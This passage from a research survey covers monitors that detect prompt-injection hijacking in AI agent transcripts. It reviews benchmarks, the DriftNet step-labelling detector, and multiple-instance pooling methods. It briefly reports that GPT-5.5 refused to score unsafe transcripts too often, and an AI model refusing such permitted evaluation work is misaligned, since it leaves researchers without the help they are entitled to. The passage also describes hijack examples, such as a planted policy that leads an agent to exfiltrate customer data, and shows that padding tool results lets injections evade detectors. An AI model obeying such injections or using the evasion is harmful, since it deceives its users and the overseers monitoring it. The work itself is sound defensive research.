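| RePolicy-4B | 97.2 | 99.4 | 82.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.5 | 95.5 | 86.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.4 | 96.8 | 87.4 |

The HINTBench scores are high partly because about 82% of the runs in this version of the test were unsafe, so flagging every run would already give an F1 of about 90. AgentDoG-4B scored 90.25, the same as flagging everything would. The top scores are more informative because they limit how many safe runs a model could have flagged. With this mix, MiMo-V2.5-Pro could score 98.6 only by flagging at most about 13% of the safe runs, and Sonnet could score 96.5 only by flagging at most about 34%.

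Sonnet 4.6's F1 for unsafe runs was 89.4 in Wang and colleagues' test and 96.5 in this one, so better models can't explain all of the improvement. The two tests used different selections of runs and different prompts. Detection on HINTBench may be closer to solved than the original results suggest, but these results don't show whether newer models are also better at finding the faulty step.

### ATBench and R-Judge: one label for the whole run

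The other two benchmarks in the table have no step labels. ATBench gives each transcript a verdict and labels its 497 unsafe transcripts with a source of risk, a type of failure and a type of harm. R-Judge pairs a verdict with a description of the risk. According to Li and colleagues, R-Judge's 564 records average about five turns and 470 tokens, so each has much less to search through than a HINTBench transcript.

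A whole-transcript score depends heavily on how the test is run. On ATBench, Li and colleagues measured an F1 of 76.7 for GPT-5.4, which flagged about 40% of the safe runs, while Jiang and colleagues measured 96.8 for the same model. The gap was larger for a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which scored 25.5 in one paper and 75.8 in the other. The prompts differed, and the benchmark version may have differed too, since an earlier release has 500 transcripts and averages well under half as many tokens.

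Some models also refuse to score complete unsafe transcripts. *BraveGuard* (2026), which trains detectors for agents that operate computers, compared its detectors with GPT-5.4 as a judge because GPT-5.5 refused too often.

A verdict label doesn't show whether a monitor flagged a run for the right reason. GPT-5.4 struggled to identify the sources of risk in ATBench (see the first section), which suggests that the reason is often wrong. It did even worse on the type of failure, choosing correctly among fourteen types for only 13.5% of unsafe runs. Without a step label, nobody can cut the transcript at the first fault, as Wang and colleagues did, or tell an early false alarm from a timely warning.

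ATBench's developers could probably recover some of these positions, because their generator first writes a plan that specifies where the risk enters the run. People would have to check the recovered positions, since the developers' audit corrected the finer labels of 129 unsafe transcripts.

Labeling the first unsafe step in an existing benchmark takes more work. *DreamGuard* used GPT-5.1 to propose that step wherever a benchmark had no reliable label for it, and two people reviewed each proposal. If a transcript didn't show clearly which step was the first unsafe one, *DreamGuard* kept its verdict but left it out of the timing measures. A benchmark that labels only whole runs can contain such transcripts without anyone noticing.

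### When the transcript gets longer

ATBench's transcripts are short, and whole-transcript scores can behave differently on longer ones. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, had seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, score complete runs from 1 to 5 for suspicion. They lengthened the runs to more than 50,000 tokens and measured

$$\Delta = \text{mean score of harmful runs} - \text{mean score of harmless runs}.$$

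Beyond 30,000 tokens, the monitors gave harmless runs higher scores on average than harmful ones. No single threshold would work well on such scores, because lowering it to catch more attacks would raise the false-alarm rate even faster.

In a two-stage method, one model reads the transcript and writes a ledger of relevant facts, and a second model scores only the ledger. In runs of more than 50,000 tokens, this restored the gap from about zero to more than 1.5 points for most violation types tested. The comparison favours the ledger somewhat, because Yang and colleagues wrote a separate extraction prompt for each violation type but gave the ordinary monitor one general prompt. An operator who doesn't know what to look for might see a smaller gain.

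*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to compress the whole transcript into 16 vectors instead of text. A second model reads the original transcript together with these vectors and gives the probability that the run is unsafe. Training uses only whole-transcript labels, and the method produces no step scores.

With Qwen3-8B as the underlying model, TRACE reached 91.6% accuracy on ASSEBench, another set of agent transcripts, compared with 80.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. The gain on R-Judge was much smaller, from 92.4% to 93.4%, which Hong and colleagues attribute to R-Judge's short records. Removing the vectors cut R-Judge accuracy to 47.9%, but that drop overstates what compression contributes, because TRACE keeps the second model's own weights frozen and without the vectors only its final classification layer can learn the task.

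Hong and colleagues also tested TRACE on contexts of different lengths, using the LongSafety benchmark. As the context grew from almost nothing to over 8,000 words, TRACE's score on LongSafety's safety rate fell from about 79% to 76%. The score for MAGE, which updates a fixed-size memory as it reads, fell from 78% to 55%. Eight thousand words is roughly 11,000 tokens, far fewer than the 30,000 at which the Claude monitors began to score harmless runs above harmful ones.

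## DriftNet: one model that judges the transcript and labels every step

DriftNet reads a finished transcript once and returns the probability that a prompt injection hijacked the run, along with a label for every step. It is much smaller than TRACE, which judges only the run as a whole. DriftNet's outputs are both nearly perfect on the synthetic transcripts its developers made for it. However, a reimplementation did no better than guessing on transcripts from another source, so it's unclear what the model learned.

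### The AgentDrift data

Training a model this way requires a label for every step. Pinjari and Saint-Germain built AgentDrift, one of the two benchmarks in the AlignmentCheck test, for this purpose. It has 12,536 transcripts of 3 to 11 steps each, 71,024 steps in all, from agents that handle email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records. Each step has one of four labels.

| Label | Meaning | Share of steps |
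|---|---|---|
| Benign | The step serves the user's task | 72.7% |
| Injection point | The tool result carries an instruction that the agent goes on to obey | 7.8% |
| Hijacked | The action serves the attacker | 17.4% |
| Failed injection | The tool result carries an instruction that the agent refuses | 2.1% |

The 5,536 attacked runs follow three patterns. In a full hijack, every step after the injection serves the attacker. In a partial hijack, the agent obeys for one or two steps, then notices and returns to the user's task. In a delayed hijack, the agent continues the user's task, later takes a single step for the attacker, and then resumes the task.

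The other 7,000 runs consist of 4,000 ordinary harmless runs, 1,500 hard negatives and 1,500 attacks that the agent resisted. Without the last two groups, a detector could do well just by looking for wording typical of attacks. At least one of 26 suspicious terms, such as "transfer" or "audit", appears in 97% of the hard negatives and 95% of the resisted attacks, but in only 71% of the successful attacks. To classify these runs correctly, a detector is supposed to check what the agent did after reading the suspicious text and whether the user had asked for that action.

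The language model that wrote the transcripts also labelled them. It had separate instructions and one worked example for each of the six kinds of run (the three attack patterns and the three kinds of harmless run). A program then rejected any transcript that used an unavailable tool or put the labels in an impossible order. Pinjari and Saint-Germain read 1,200 of the accepted transcripts and estimate that 99.6% are labelled correctly.

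### How the model works

DriftNet turns each step into text and passes it to a sentence encoder, an existing model that converts text into a list of 768 numbers. The encoder is frozen, so training doesn't change it. DriftNet adds four numbers based on the arguments of the tool call. One shows whether the arguments contain an email address, two concern email addresses outside the user's contacts and their organisations, and one concerns outside web addresses.

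In one banking run, the user asks about a $10,000 loan. The tool that looks up the fees also returns a fake policy, which tells the agent to send the customer's information to an outside address. All four numbers are zero at this step, because the agent has only looked up fees. Three of them rise above zero only at the next step, when the agent obeys the instruction and adds the outside address as a beneficiary.

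A small transformer then processes the sequence, so that the representation of each step can draw on all the others, including later ones. The model needs the later steps to tell an injection point from a failed injection. If $h_t$ is the final representation of step $t$, the two outputs are

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\!\left(f\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\right)\right), \qquad q_t = \text{softmax}(g(h_t)).$$

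Here $f$ and $g$ are small neural networks, $\hat{y}$ is the probability that the run was hijacked, and $q_t$ contains the probabilities of the four labels for step $t$.

The transcript output therefore averages representations that already include context. This avoids the problem in the read-and-send example, where averaging isolated steps lost their order. Dilution could still be a problem in runs much longer than AgentDrift's.

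### Whether training the outputs together helps

DriftNet learns both tasks at once by minimising the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{transcript}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}, \qquad \lambda = 1.$$

The step loss gives rare labels more weight, so an error on a failed injection counts about 35 times as much as one on a benign step.

No experiment tests whether joint training helps. Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained 20 versions of the model with different sizes and training settings, and the F1 for transcripts stayed between 0.983 and 0.993 on validation data. But every version used both losses with $\lambda = 1$ and averaged the steps. A test would require training a separate model for each task and comparing these with the joint model.

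The separate transcript output may not be necessary. In AgentDrift, a run counts as attacked exactly when it contains a hijacked step, so a monitor could flag any run with a step it labels as hijacked. Pinjari and Saint-Germain don't report how well this rule would work.

### Results on unseen tasks

The test set has 1,722 transcripts, and none of their tasks appear in the training data. Pinjari and Saint-Germain ran their chosen model on it only once. DriftNet caught 763 of the 775 attacked runs and flagged 14 of the 947 others, for an F1 of 0.983. It flagged none of the 218 resisted attacks and 6 of the 204 hard negatives. It found the exact injection point in 98.7% of attacked runs, and its mean IoU for the hijacked steps was 0.979.

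The comparison below is with a logistic regression on six simple features, such as the number of steps, outside recipients and suspicious terms.

| Pattern | Runs | Caught by the baseline | Caught by DriftNet | Exact injection point | IoU of hijacked steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | 450 | 90.2% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.998 |
| Partial hijack | 208 | 11.1% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.964 |
| Delayed hijack | 117 | 17.1% | 93.2% | 94.9% | 0.936 |

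DriftNet's two outputs sometimes disagree. The transcript output missed eight delayed hijacks, but the step output mislabelled the injection point in only six. So in at least two runs, DriftNet labelled the injection point correctly and still judged the run harmless.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain argue that DriftNet must be using the order of actions, because it catches far more partial and delayed hijacks than the baseline and raises fewer false alarms. But they made the baseline crude on purpose, so beating it doesn't show that DriftNet uses more than wording. Abbasi and colleagues trained a word-frequency classifier that ignores the order of the steps, and its AUROC on AgentDrift was 0.999. Their test was somewhat easier because it allowed familiar tasks, but the result still shows that wording alone nearly separates the classes.

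### The 26 errors

Pinjari and Saint-Germain read all 12 missed attacks and all 14 false alarms. Eight of the misses were delayed hijacks, three were partial and one was full. In 11 of the 12 misses, the hijacked actions were internal operations, such as freezing a card or moving an email, so the recipient features had nothing to detect.

DriftNet was also confident in its errors, giving 11 of the missed attacks a probability below 0.12 and 12 of the false alarms a probability above 0.99. Changing the threshold would therefore fix very few of the errors, and an operator shouldn't read the scores as real probabilities.

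In 9 of the 12 misses, the step labelled as the injection point contained no readable instruction. Pinjari and Saint-Germain conclude that these misses reflect mistakes in the data more than a weakness of the detector. That seems reasonable, but they read only the errors. These nine runs alone are 1.2% of the attacked test runs, about three times the error rate that the manual check found across the whole dataset. Some of the 763 attacks that DriftNet caught may have no readable instruction either. If so, DriftNet must have used other evidence, possibly the hijacked actions or just the style of the text. Reading a sample of the correct detections would help settle this.

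Most of the false alarms came from web and coding runs. Ordinary browsing often involves sites outside the user's organisation, so its recipient features resemble those of an attack. Routine coding work, such as applying security patches or cleaning up files, can resemble what an attacker would do after breaking in.

Legitimate email to strangers could cause similar false alarms, but only about 10% of AgentDrift's hard negatives involve an outside recipient. In the others, any request that looks suspicious stays within the user's organisation, so the low false-alarm rate on hard negatives may not hold for an agent that often writes to new clients.

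### The independent test

Pinjari and Saint-Germain hadn't released DriftNet's code, so Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt the model from its description. They left out the agent's reasoning and scored only whole transcripts. On the unseen tasks, their version had an F1 of 0.973, close to the original's 0.983, though they caution that the settings weren't identical.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
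|---|---|---|
| AgentDrift | New AgentDrift runs | 0.998 |
| Four AgentDrift domains | The fifth domain | 0.904 to 0.959 |
| AgentDrift | AgentDojo | 0.481 |
| AgentDojo | New AgentDojo tasks | 0.956 |

The model trained on AgentDrift did no better than guessing on AgentDojo (95% AUROC interval 0.399 to 0.560). The same design did well when trained on AgentDojo, so it can learn to separate those runs. AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either benchmark, also ranked the AgentDojo runs well, so the tool calls contain usable evidence.

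The two benchmarks differ in their tools, their attacks, how the transcripts were produced and what counts as a successful attack, so Abbasi and colleagues can't tell which difference caused the failure. Unfamiliar tools probably don't fully explain it, because AgentDrift's five domains have no tools in common and the model still ranked runs well in a domain it wasn't trained on.

Even there, the alert threshold stopped working. It was set to catch 80% of attacks, but when Abbasi and colleagues held out banking, the model caught only 34.5% of banking attacks. When they held out web browsing, it flagged 10.6% of harmless web runs, compared with 0.1% of harmless runs in the ordinary test. An operator who adds a new kind of agent would need to recheck the threshold, even if the ranking still looks good.

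Other injection detectors have similar problems. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compared fifteen of them and found that their rankings transferred poorly between benchmarks. The detector that scored best on the BIPIA benchmark had been trained on BIPIA's own inputs, and it missed nearly every injection in AgentDojo. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports a milder drop for malicious-prompt classifiers, whose AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912 when they were tested on a dataset entirely absent from training.

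### Surface cues in the synthetic data

A detector can separate AgentDrift's classes by features that have nothing to do with hijacking. Abbasi and colleagues found the token "2026" in 74% of ordinary harmless training transcripts and 85% of resisted attacks, but in only 5% of successful attacks. In their word-frequency classifier, it was the strongest sign that a run was harmless. Pinjari and Saint-Germain found that the attacks also reuse stock phrases, with 29% of the planted instructions including an address at the same invented domain, ext-audit.com.

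The names of the fictional users are another cue. The programs that generated the different kinds of run started at the same time, and many drew their own set of users and contacts, so most users appear in only one kind of run in every domain except email. On the unseen-task split, a simple lookup table of which users were attacked in training classifies 86.9% of transcripts correctly, compared with 55.0% for calling every run harmless.

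DriftNet probably doesn't depend much on this cue. In email, where every kind of run has the same users, the lookup is useless, but DriftNet still has an F1 of 0.990. Abbasi and colleagues' word-frequency classifier did just as well after they hid the names. The cues seem to be spread across so much of the wording that removing any one makes little difference.

Resisted attacks may be especially easy to recognise because the instructions for generating them required the agent to explain its refusal in two or three sentences. These explanations average 54 words, while the agent's reasoning at a typical step is only about 80 characters long. DriftNet reads the reasoning, so its perfect record on the 218 resisted attacks may partly come from recognising long refusals. An agent that silently ignored the planted instruction would give DriftNet no written refusal to recognise.

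AgentDojo has its own shortcut, which is to search for five fixed attack phrases. Abbasi and colleagues found that at least one of them appears in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and none appear in the runs without an attack, so the search gives an AUROC of 0.998. But the phrases also appear in 94.7% of the runs in which the attack failed, so the same search would separate successful from failed attacks with an AUROC of only about 0.52. The rebuilt model's test had no failed attacks among the harmless runs, so its 0.956 within AgentDojo may show mostly that it can detect an attempted attack.

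### Padding the tool result

Tool results in AgentDrift's attacked runs tend to be short, even at steps where nothing is wrong. A detector can learn to treat short results as a sign of attack, but an attacker can easily make the planted text longer. Abbasi and colleagues tested this by adding 1,200 characters to the tool results that carried the injection. Those results average 189 characters without padding.

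The rebuilt DriftNet's recall fell from 79.6% to 53.1%. Recall fell much further for detectors that used the length of the results directly. It dropped from 77.1% to 3.3% for a logistic regression and from 68.2% to zero for a small neural network.

DriftNet has no separate input for length, so it's less obvious why padding affects it. It may have learned the same cue through the text encoder. Or the encoder may have to fit the whole step into one list of numbers, so that extra text leaves less room for the planted instruction. The test doesn't distinguish these explanations. It also doesn't show whether agents would still obey the padded instructions, because Abbasi and colleagues edited finished transcripts without rerunning the agents.

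### How much the localisation result shows

The injection point in AgentDrift is easy to predict without reading the planted instruction. It is step 3 in 91% of full hijacks and step 2 in nearly all partial and delayed hijacks. A program that always picked step 3 would be right in 51% of attacked runs. Given whether the run was a full hijack, a program could choose between the two steps and be right in 95%. DriftNet's 98.7% is only about 4 points higher, a much smaller improvement than the figure alone suggests.

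Pinjari and Saint-Germain argue that the users' names can't explain the step labels, because a name doesn't determine which step is at fault. But outside email, the name often reveals the attack pattern, and the pattern nearly always determines the injection point. The wording could also reveal the pattern, even in email, because the generator had separate instructions for each pattern. Once a detector identifies a run as a full hijack and locates the injection, it can label the hijacked steps, because they are all the steps that follow.

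Delayed hijacks provide better evidence, because the hijacked step comes later and its position can vary. DriftNet's IoU on these runs is still 0.936. But in a five-step run with the injection at step 2, a delayed hijack can occur only at step 4, so position helps here too. Comparing DriftNet with a baseline given only the pattern and the length of the run would show how much DriftNet gains from reading the steps.

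The results show that a small, cheap model can learn to mark the injection point and the hijacked steps separately when it is trained on labels for every step and the test data closely resembles the training data. It is still unclear whether the model finds those steps by recognising a hijack, or whether it would find them in transcripts from a real agent.

Nobody has tested DriftNet's localisation on a second benchmark. The AUROC of 0.481 measures detection, and a detector can rank runs badly but still rank the steps within each run well, as an earlier example showed. AgentDojo would allow at least part of this test, because searching for its five attack phrases would find the injection point in almost every hijacked run. People would still have to label the steps that served the attacker.

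## Learning step scores from whole-transcript labels

Pinjari and Saint-Germain could train DriftNet on step labels because the language model that wrote their transcripts also labelled each step. Transcripts from real agents don't come with such labels. *StepSafe* (2026), which trains a monitor to decide when to intervene, notes that public benchmarks provide only one label per transcript, so it used GPT-5.6 Luna to label the steps. Having people check such labels is slow and expensive.

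Multiple-instance learning trains a model to score steps using only run labels, which costs less than labeling each step. The run is called a "bag" and its steps are called "instances". The model scores each step, a pooling rule combines the scores, and training adjusts the model until the pooled score matches the run's label. The steps with high scores may then be the harmful ones, but the training doesn't guarantee this.

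### The multiple-instance assumption

The standard assumption is that a run is harmful if and only if at least one of its steps is harmful:

$$y(\tau) = \max_t y_t,$$

where $y_t$ is 1 for a harmful step and 0 otherwise. A "harmless" label therefore clears every step in the run, while a "harmful" label leaves open which step is to blame. The model has to find steps that occur in harmful runs and not in harmless ones.

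The choice of harmless runs affects which step the model learns to score as risky. Pinjari and Saint-Germain note that another project, AgentDoG, labels a run safe if the agent resisted an injection. With such runs in the training data, planted instructions appear in both classes, so training favors a high score for step 6 of the invoice transcript, where the agent starts to obey. Without those runs, the model could get every run label right by giving a high score to step 5, where the planted instructions appear.

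Agent harm can break the assumption. Harm by omission may leave no harmful step, and harm can also come from a combination of steps, as in the read-and-send example. The survey *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016) gives the example of a traffic jam, which no single car causes. *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* (2023) describes a looser assumption in which a bag is positive if it contains enough instances of each of several kinds. One read and one send would satisfy this looser assumption, but so would the harmless run that sends first and reads later, because it ignores order. As before, scoring each step together with its history solves the ordering problem.

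The label may also measure the wrong thing. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) points out that common benchmarks give full credit to an agent that finishes its task by bypassing authorisation or inventing a confirmation. If the training label is task success, the invoice run counts as good, and training lowers the risk scores of the three steps that leaked the salary file.

### How each pooling rule spreads the training signal

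When a run is labelled harmful, training raises its pooled score $\hat{y}$. How much training changes the score of step $t$ depends on the derivative $\partial \hat{y} / \partial s_t$. For a harmless run, the changes have the same relative sizes but the opposite direction. The table gives the derivatives for a constructed four-step run early in training, when the model's scores are still arbitrary.

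| Pooling rule | Step scored 0.1 | Step scored 0.2 | Step scored 0.6 | Step scored 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Noisy-or | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Linear softmax | −0.18 | −0.01 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Weakest link, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Weakest link, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Using the maximum step score as the score for the whole run trains the model on only one step per run. If the model initially scores a harmless step highest in a harmful run, training raises that step's score and gives the harmful steps no training signal. Using the mean pushes up every step's score equally, so opening the printing bill is pushed up as much as sending the salary file. Only the harmless runs correct this, by pushing down the scores of the same ordinary steps.

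Noisy-or pooling gives every step a training signal, but the signal can fade before the model learns which steps are harmful. If each of sixty steps scores 0.05, the pooled score is already 0.954, so a harmful run of that length produces almost no further training signal even though no step has a high score.

Linear softmax averages the step scores, weighting each score by itself, so the pooled score is $\sum_t s_t^2 / \sum_t s_t$. When a run is labeled harmful, training raises step scores that are above half the pooled score and lowers the rest.

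Attention pooling uses a separate part of the network to set the weights, so training adjusts each step's score in proportion to the weight the network has learned to give it. *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2018) identifies a flaw in the version that averages step scores. In a harmless run, the network can lower the pooled score by moving weight away from a high-scoring step, without lowering that step's score. The network can then classify the run correctly while still wrongly flagging the step.

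They tested five rules on ten-second sound recordings. The training labels listed only which of 17 vehicle and warning sounds a recording contained, while the 488 test recordings also had labels for when each sound occurred. They scored localisation on one-second segments.

| Pooling rule | Whole recording, F1 | Localisation, precision | Localisation, recall | Localisation, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
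| Maximum | 45.3 | 49.0 | 27.7 | 35.4 |
| Mean | 50.0 | 36.0 | 48.5 | 41.3 |
| Linear softmax | 49.5 | 45.6 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| Exponential softmax | 48.5 | 38.2 | 48.6 | 42.8 |
| Attention | 49.2 | 36.8 | 44.2 | 40.1 |

The errors are consistent with the derivatives. The maximum rule missed most of the segments that contained a sound, while the mean and attention flagged many segments that contained none. The last four rules were within 1.5 points of one another on whole recordings, so a developer who looked only at detection would not have noticed that they differed in localisation.

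The same researchers tested noisy-or in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (2018). It nearly matched the maximum on whole recordings, with an F1 of 49.6 against 50.1. On localisation, its F1 was 40.9 against 45.8 for the maximum, even with thresholds tuned on the test set for both. In a speech task, the noisy-or model gave one sound a probability of about 0.02 in each of 130 frames. Noisy-or combined these into a probability of 0.93 for the whole utterance, without locating the sound in any frame.

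### The weakest-link method

Jia and colleagues designed the softmax-weighted average, the compromise between the maximum and the mean described earlier, for this kind of training. They wanted to find the first mistake in a chain of mathematical reasoning from only the correctness of the final answer. They treat a chain as wrong if and only if at least one step is wrong.

The paper contrasts this with two existing ways to assign blame. One adds or averages the step scores, which blames all steps equally. The other has a model continue the chain many times from each step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. That measures how likely the continuation is to succeed, so a correct step just before a difficult one can get a low score.

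In their method, the chain up to step $t$ has a true label of 1 if it contains any error, so once an error occurs, the label stays 1 for every later step. A language model reads the chain once, and a small classifier estimates, at the end of each step, the probability that the chain so far contains an error. In one test chain, step 3 multiplies 6 by 518,400 incorrectly, and the estimates for the four steps are 0.14, 0.07, 0.99 and 0.99.

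This design allows a shortcut because the last prefix is the whole chain, so a model can predict the outcome from it and ignore the earlier prefixes. When Jia and colleagues trained with the maximum step score, the scores on wrong chains stayed near zero until the final step and then jumped. Error localisation improved at first and then collapsed. An agent monitor that reads the history at every step would have the same shortcut.

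The softmax weights give every step some of the signal, and steps with higher scores get more. During training, the method treats the weights as constants. Otherwise, the derivatives at $\alpha = 0.2$ in the table above would become −0.05, −0.04, 1.08 and 0.01, and an early wrong guess would reinforce itself. On one benchmark, holding the weights constant raised the average F1 from 62.5 to 64.3.

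Jia and colleagues also prove that, for a small enough $\alpha$, the true step labels uniquely minimize the expected loss, except in cases with probability zero. The proof assumes a limit on how much more often any set of harmless items appears in bad bags than in good ones. This assumption could fail if an agent always obeyed a certain kind of planted instruction, because the harmless step before it obeyed would then occur only in harmful runs. The theorem also covers only the minimum of the loss, which training may not reach.

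*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses a related idea to catch harmful output while a language model is still generating it. It trains a probe on labels for whole exchanges and applies softmax weights to the loss at each token, whereas the weakest-link method applies them to the scores.

### Locating the error and choosing the right answer

For the main experiments, Jia and colleagues trained on 445,000 chains labelled only by their final answers. They tested localisation on ProcessBench, a set of about 3,400 chains in which people had marked the first error, if any. The model must name exactly that step, or flag nothing if the chain is correct.

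In a separate outcome test, another model wrote 8, 32 or 64 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems, and the trained model picked one. The score is the share of picks with the right final answer, averaged over three solution-writing models and the three solution counts. The table compares four methods trained on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The localisation figures are unweighted averages over ProcessBench's four parts.

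| Method | How it assigns blame | First error located | Correct chains left unflagged | Right answer picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | By the step's own score | 28% | 88% | 55.2% |
| PQM | By ranking steps around an estimated first error | 25% | 82% | 52.0% |
| MathShepherd | By success of continuations | 18% | 95% | 53.8% |
| ImplicitPRM | Equally | 36% | 30% | 49.6% |

The weakest-link method best balances finding errors against wrongly flagging correct chains, but it still misplaces or misses the first error in almost three quarters of wrong chains. ImplicitPRM finds more errors but also flags 70% of correct chains, as one would expect from a method that blames every step equally. MathShepherd locates far fewer errors than the weakest-link method but picks answers almost as well, so good results on outcomes are poor evidence that the step scores are right.

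The weakest-link method's lead over PQM is also fragile. On ProcessBench's own measure, the harmonic mean of the two localisation accuracies, it averaged 40.2 against PQM's 38.1. But Jia and colleagues chose $\alpha = 1$ using the step labels in one of the four parts. Without that part, the averages are 37.3 and 36.2, and PQM does better on the two hardest parts. With a smaller 3-billion-parameter model, the weakest-link method's lead is much clearer, at 36.0 against 29.8 for the next best method on the same three parts.

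To remove the problem of lucky answers, Jia and colleagues ran a further experiment on 30,000 chains whose errors people had marked. They labelled a chain wrong if it contained any error, so the multiple-instance assumption held exactly. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the method averaged 64.3 on ProcessBench, ahead of mean and attention pooling and close to a model trained on the step labels. When they replaced 20% of the correct chains with flawed ones labelled correct, the score fell only to 62.0. This is encouraging for agent data in which some harmful runs are labelled harmless. Jia and colleagues didn't test the opposite error, where a run labelled harmful has no harmful step.

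All of these chains are written reasoning, and none comes from an agent that uses tools. Most are mathematics, though one test used questions from a wider range of fields, such as physics, law and psychology. The same method could label the openings of agent runs, since a file leaked early in a run remains leaked whatever the agent does next. But checking an agent's run for harm takes more work than checking a final answer in mathematics.

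The temperature $\alpha$ would also have to be chosen carefully. The best values were 1, 0.2 and 0.03 in the three settings, and without some step labels it is hard to know which value to use. Suppose a ten-step run has one harmful action, and the model scores it 1 and every other action 0. At $\alpha = 1$, the pooled score is only 0.23, so training would penalise the model for correct scores. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the pooled score is 0.94. Scoring openings helps if the harm comes early, because every longer opening also counts as harmful, but it doesn't help if the harm is in the last step. Jia and colleagues' chains usually had fewer than a few dozen steps, and they don't know whether the method works on much longer ones.

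### SafeMIL and PPGuide: learning from robot runs

*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) applies multiple-instance learning to sequences of actions by simulated robots. The data were 50 runs known to break a safety limit, such as a speed limit, and 200 unlabelled runs, some safe and some not. The goal was to learn a score for how unsafe each action is, then train a robot to imitate the runs with low scores.

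Their bags are sets of runs rather than sets of steps, and each contains 128 short segments drawn either from the bad runs or from the unlabelled ones. The method adds up the step costs in each bag and trains the cost function so that the bad bag has the higher total. Within a bag, training raises or lowers every step's cost by nearly the same amount, as it would if the costs were averaged. An action ends up with a high cost if it is more common in the bad runs than in the unlabelled ones.

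The resulting robots had lower safety costs than those from the best competing method in four of six tasks. In a swimming task, their excess cost over a reference robot was 10.2, compared with 60.4 for the competing method. In one navigation task, their excess cost was much higher, at 39.2 compared with 4.8. The source data included the true cost of every step, which Burnwal and colleagues removed before training, but they don't report comparing the learned costs with the true ones. In the two tasks where they tried it, weighting single steps by their learned costs worked about as well as weighting whole runs, so the robots' performance doesn't show that the costs pick out the right steps.

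In *PPGuide*, Wang, Jha and colleagues (2026) try to pick out the steps relevant to failure. They collected successful and failed runs from robot-arm controllers and trained an attention model to predict each run's outcome. They labeled a short stretch of a failed run "failure-relevant" if its attention weight was more than two standard deviations above average. They then trained a second classifier on these labels and used it to steer the controller away from similar actions.

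Steering raised the success rate in most of the 16 combinations of task and controller, for example from 62% to 72% when fitting a square part and from 68% to 76% when moving objects between two arms. In one combination, the rate fell from 30% to 28%. The reported rates are all multiples of 2%, which is consistent with 50 trials each. With so few trials, many of the smaller gains could be due to chance.

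Wang, Jha and colleagues didn't check the failure labels against the truth either. A cutoff of two standard deviations selects only about 2% of any bell-shaped set of weights, even if the weights are meaningless, but they take the ratio of irrelevant to relevant stretches, more than ten to one, as a sign of the model's precision. They acknowledge that the model could pick up an irrelevant feature that recurs in failed runs, and that the method isn't designed for failures that build up slowly.

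A direct test for agents would take fairly little work. A researcher could hide AgentDrift's step labels, train on the run labels with each pooling rule, and compare the resulting step scores with the hidden labels. Since the injection point in AgentDrift is almost always step 2 or 3, the comparison would need a baseline that guesses from position alone.

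## Attention pooling: whether the weights point to the risky step

PPGuide used high attention weights to pick out the moments that made a robot's run fail. An agent monitor could similarly flag a transcript and then send the reviewer to the step with the highest weight. This would need no extra computation, because the model already calculates the weights to score the transcript. But a high weight doesn't always mark a risky step.

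### How attention pooling works

Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed the method for images cut into many small pieces. Applied to a transcript, it starts with a network that turns step $t$ into a list of numbers $h_t$. The pooled representation is a weighted average of these lists:

$$z = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t h_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{\exp\left(w^\top \tanh(V h_t)\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} \exp\left(w^\top \tanh(V h_j)\right)}.$$

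The exponentials make every weight positive, and the division makes the weights sum to one. A classifier then turns $z$ into the transcript score. $V$, $w$ and the classifier are trained together on the transcript labels. Tanh is nearly linear for small inputs, which may limit what the weights can express, so a second version, gated attention, multiplies each tanh output by another learned number between 0 and 1.

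Ilse and colleagues argue that in a positive example the high weights should fall on the key items, the ones that cause the label. In one illustration, a model trained to recognise groups of handwritten digits containing a 9 gave high weights to every 9 in a group of 13 digits. In another, a heatmap of the weights on a slide of colon tissue largely matched the cells of the labelled type. Their main results measure only how well the models classify whole groups and images. On colon tissue, attention pooling had an AUC of 0.968, against 0.940 for a plain average of the representations. On breast tissue, the plain average did about as well as either version of attention.

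### Why a weight is not a contribution

Suppose the classifier is linear, with weights $c$ and no constant. The transcript score is then

$$S = c \cdot z = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t r_t, \qquad r_t = c \cdot h_t.$$

The risk value $r_t$ is the score the classifier would give the step's representation alone, and the step contributes $a_t r_t$ to the total. The table shows a hypothetical run with three steps. Its last column gives the score after removing the step and rescaling the other weights to sum to one.

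| Step | Weight | Risk value | Contribution | Score without the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 | −0.29 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.00 |

The run scores 1.0. Step 1 has the highest weight, but it lowers the score. A reviewer who went to that step would see the model's strongest evidence that the run was harmless. If a logistic function converts scores to probabilities, the run has a 73% chance of being harmful. Removing step 1 raises this to 96%, and removing step 2 lowers it to 43%.

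Step 3 is odd in a different way. It contributes 0.1, yet removing it changes nothing. If $S_{-t}$ is the score without step $t$, then

$$S - S_{-t} = \frac{a_t}{1 - a_t}\,(r_t - S),$$

so removing a step lowers the score only if its risk value is above the score of the whole run. Step 3 has a risk value of exactly 1.0, the same as the run.

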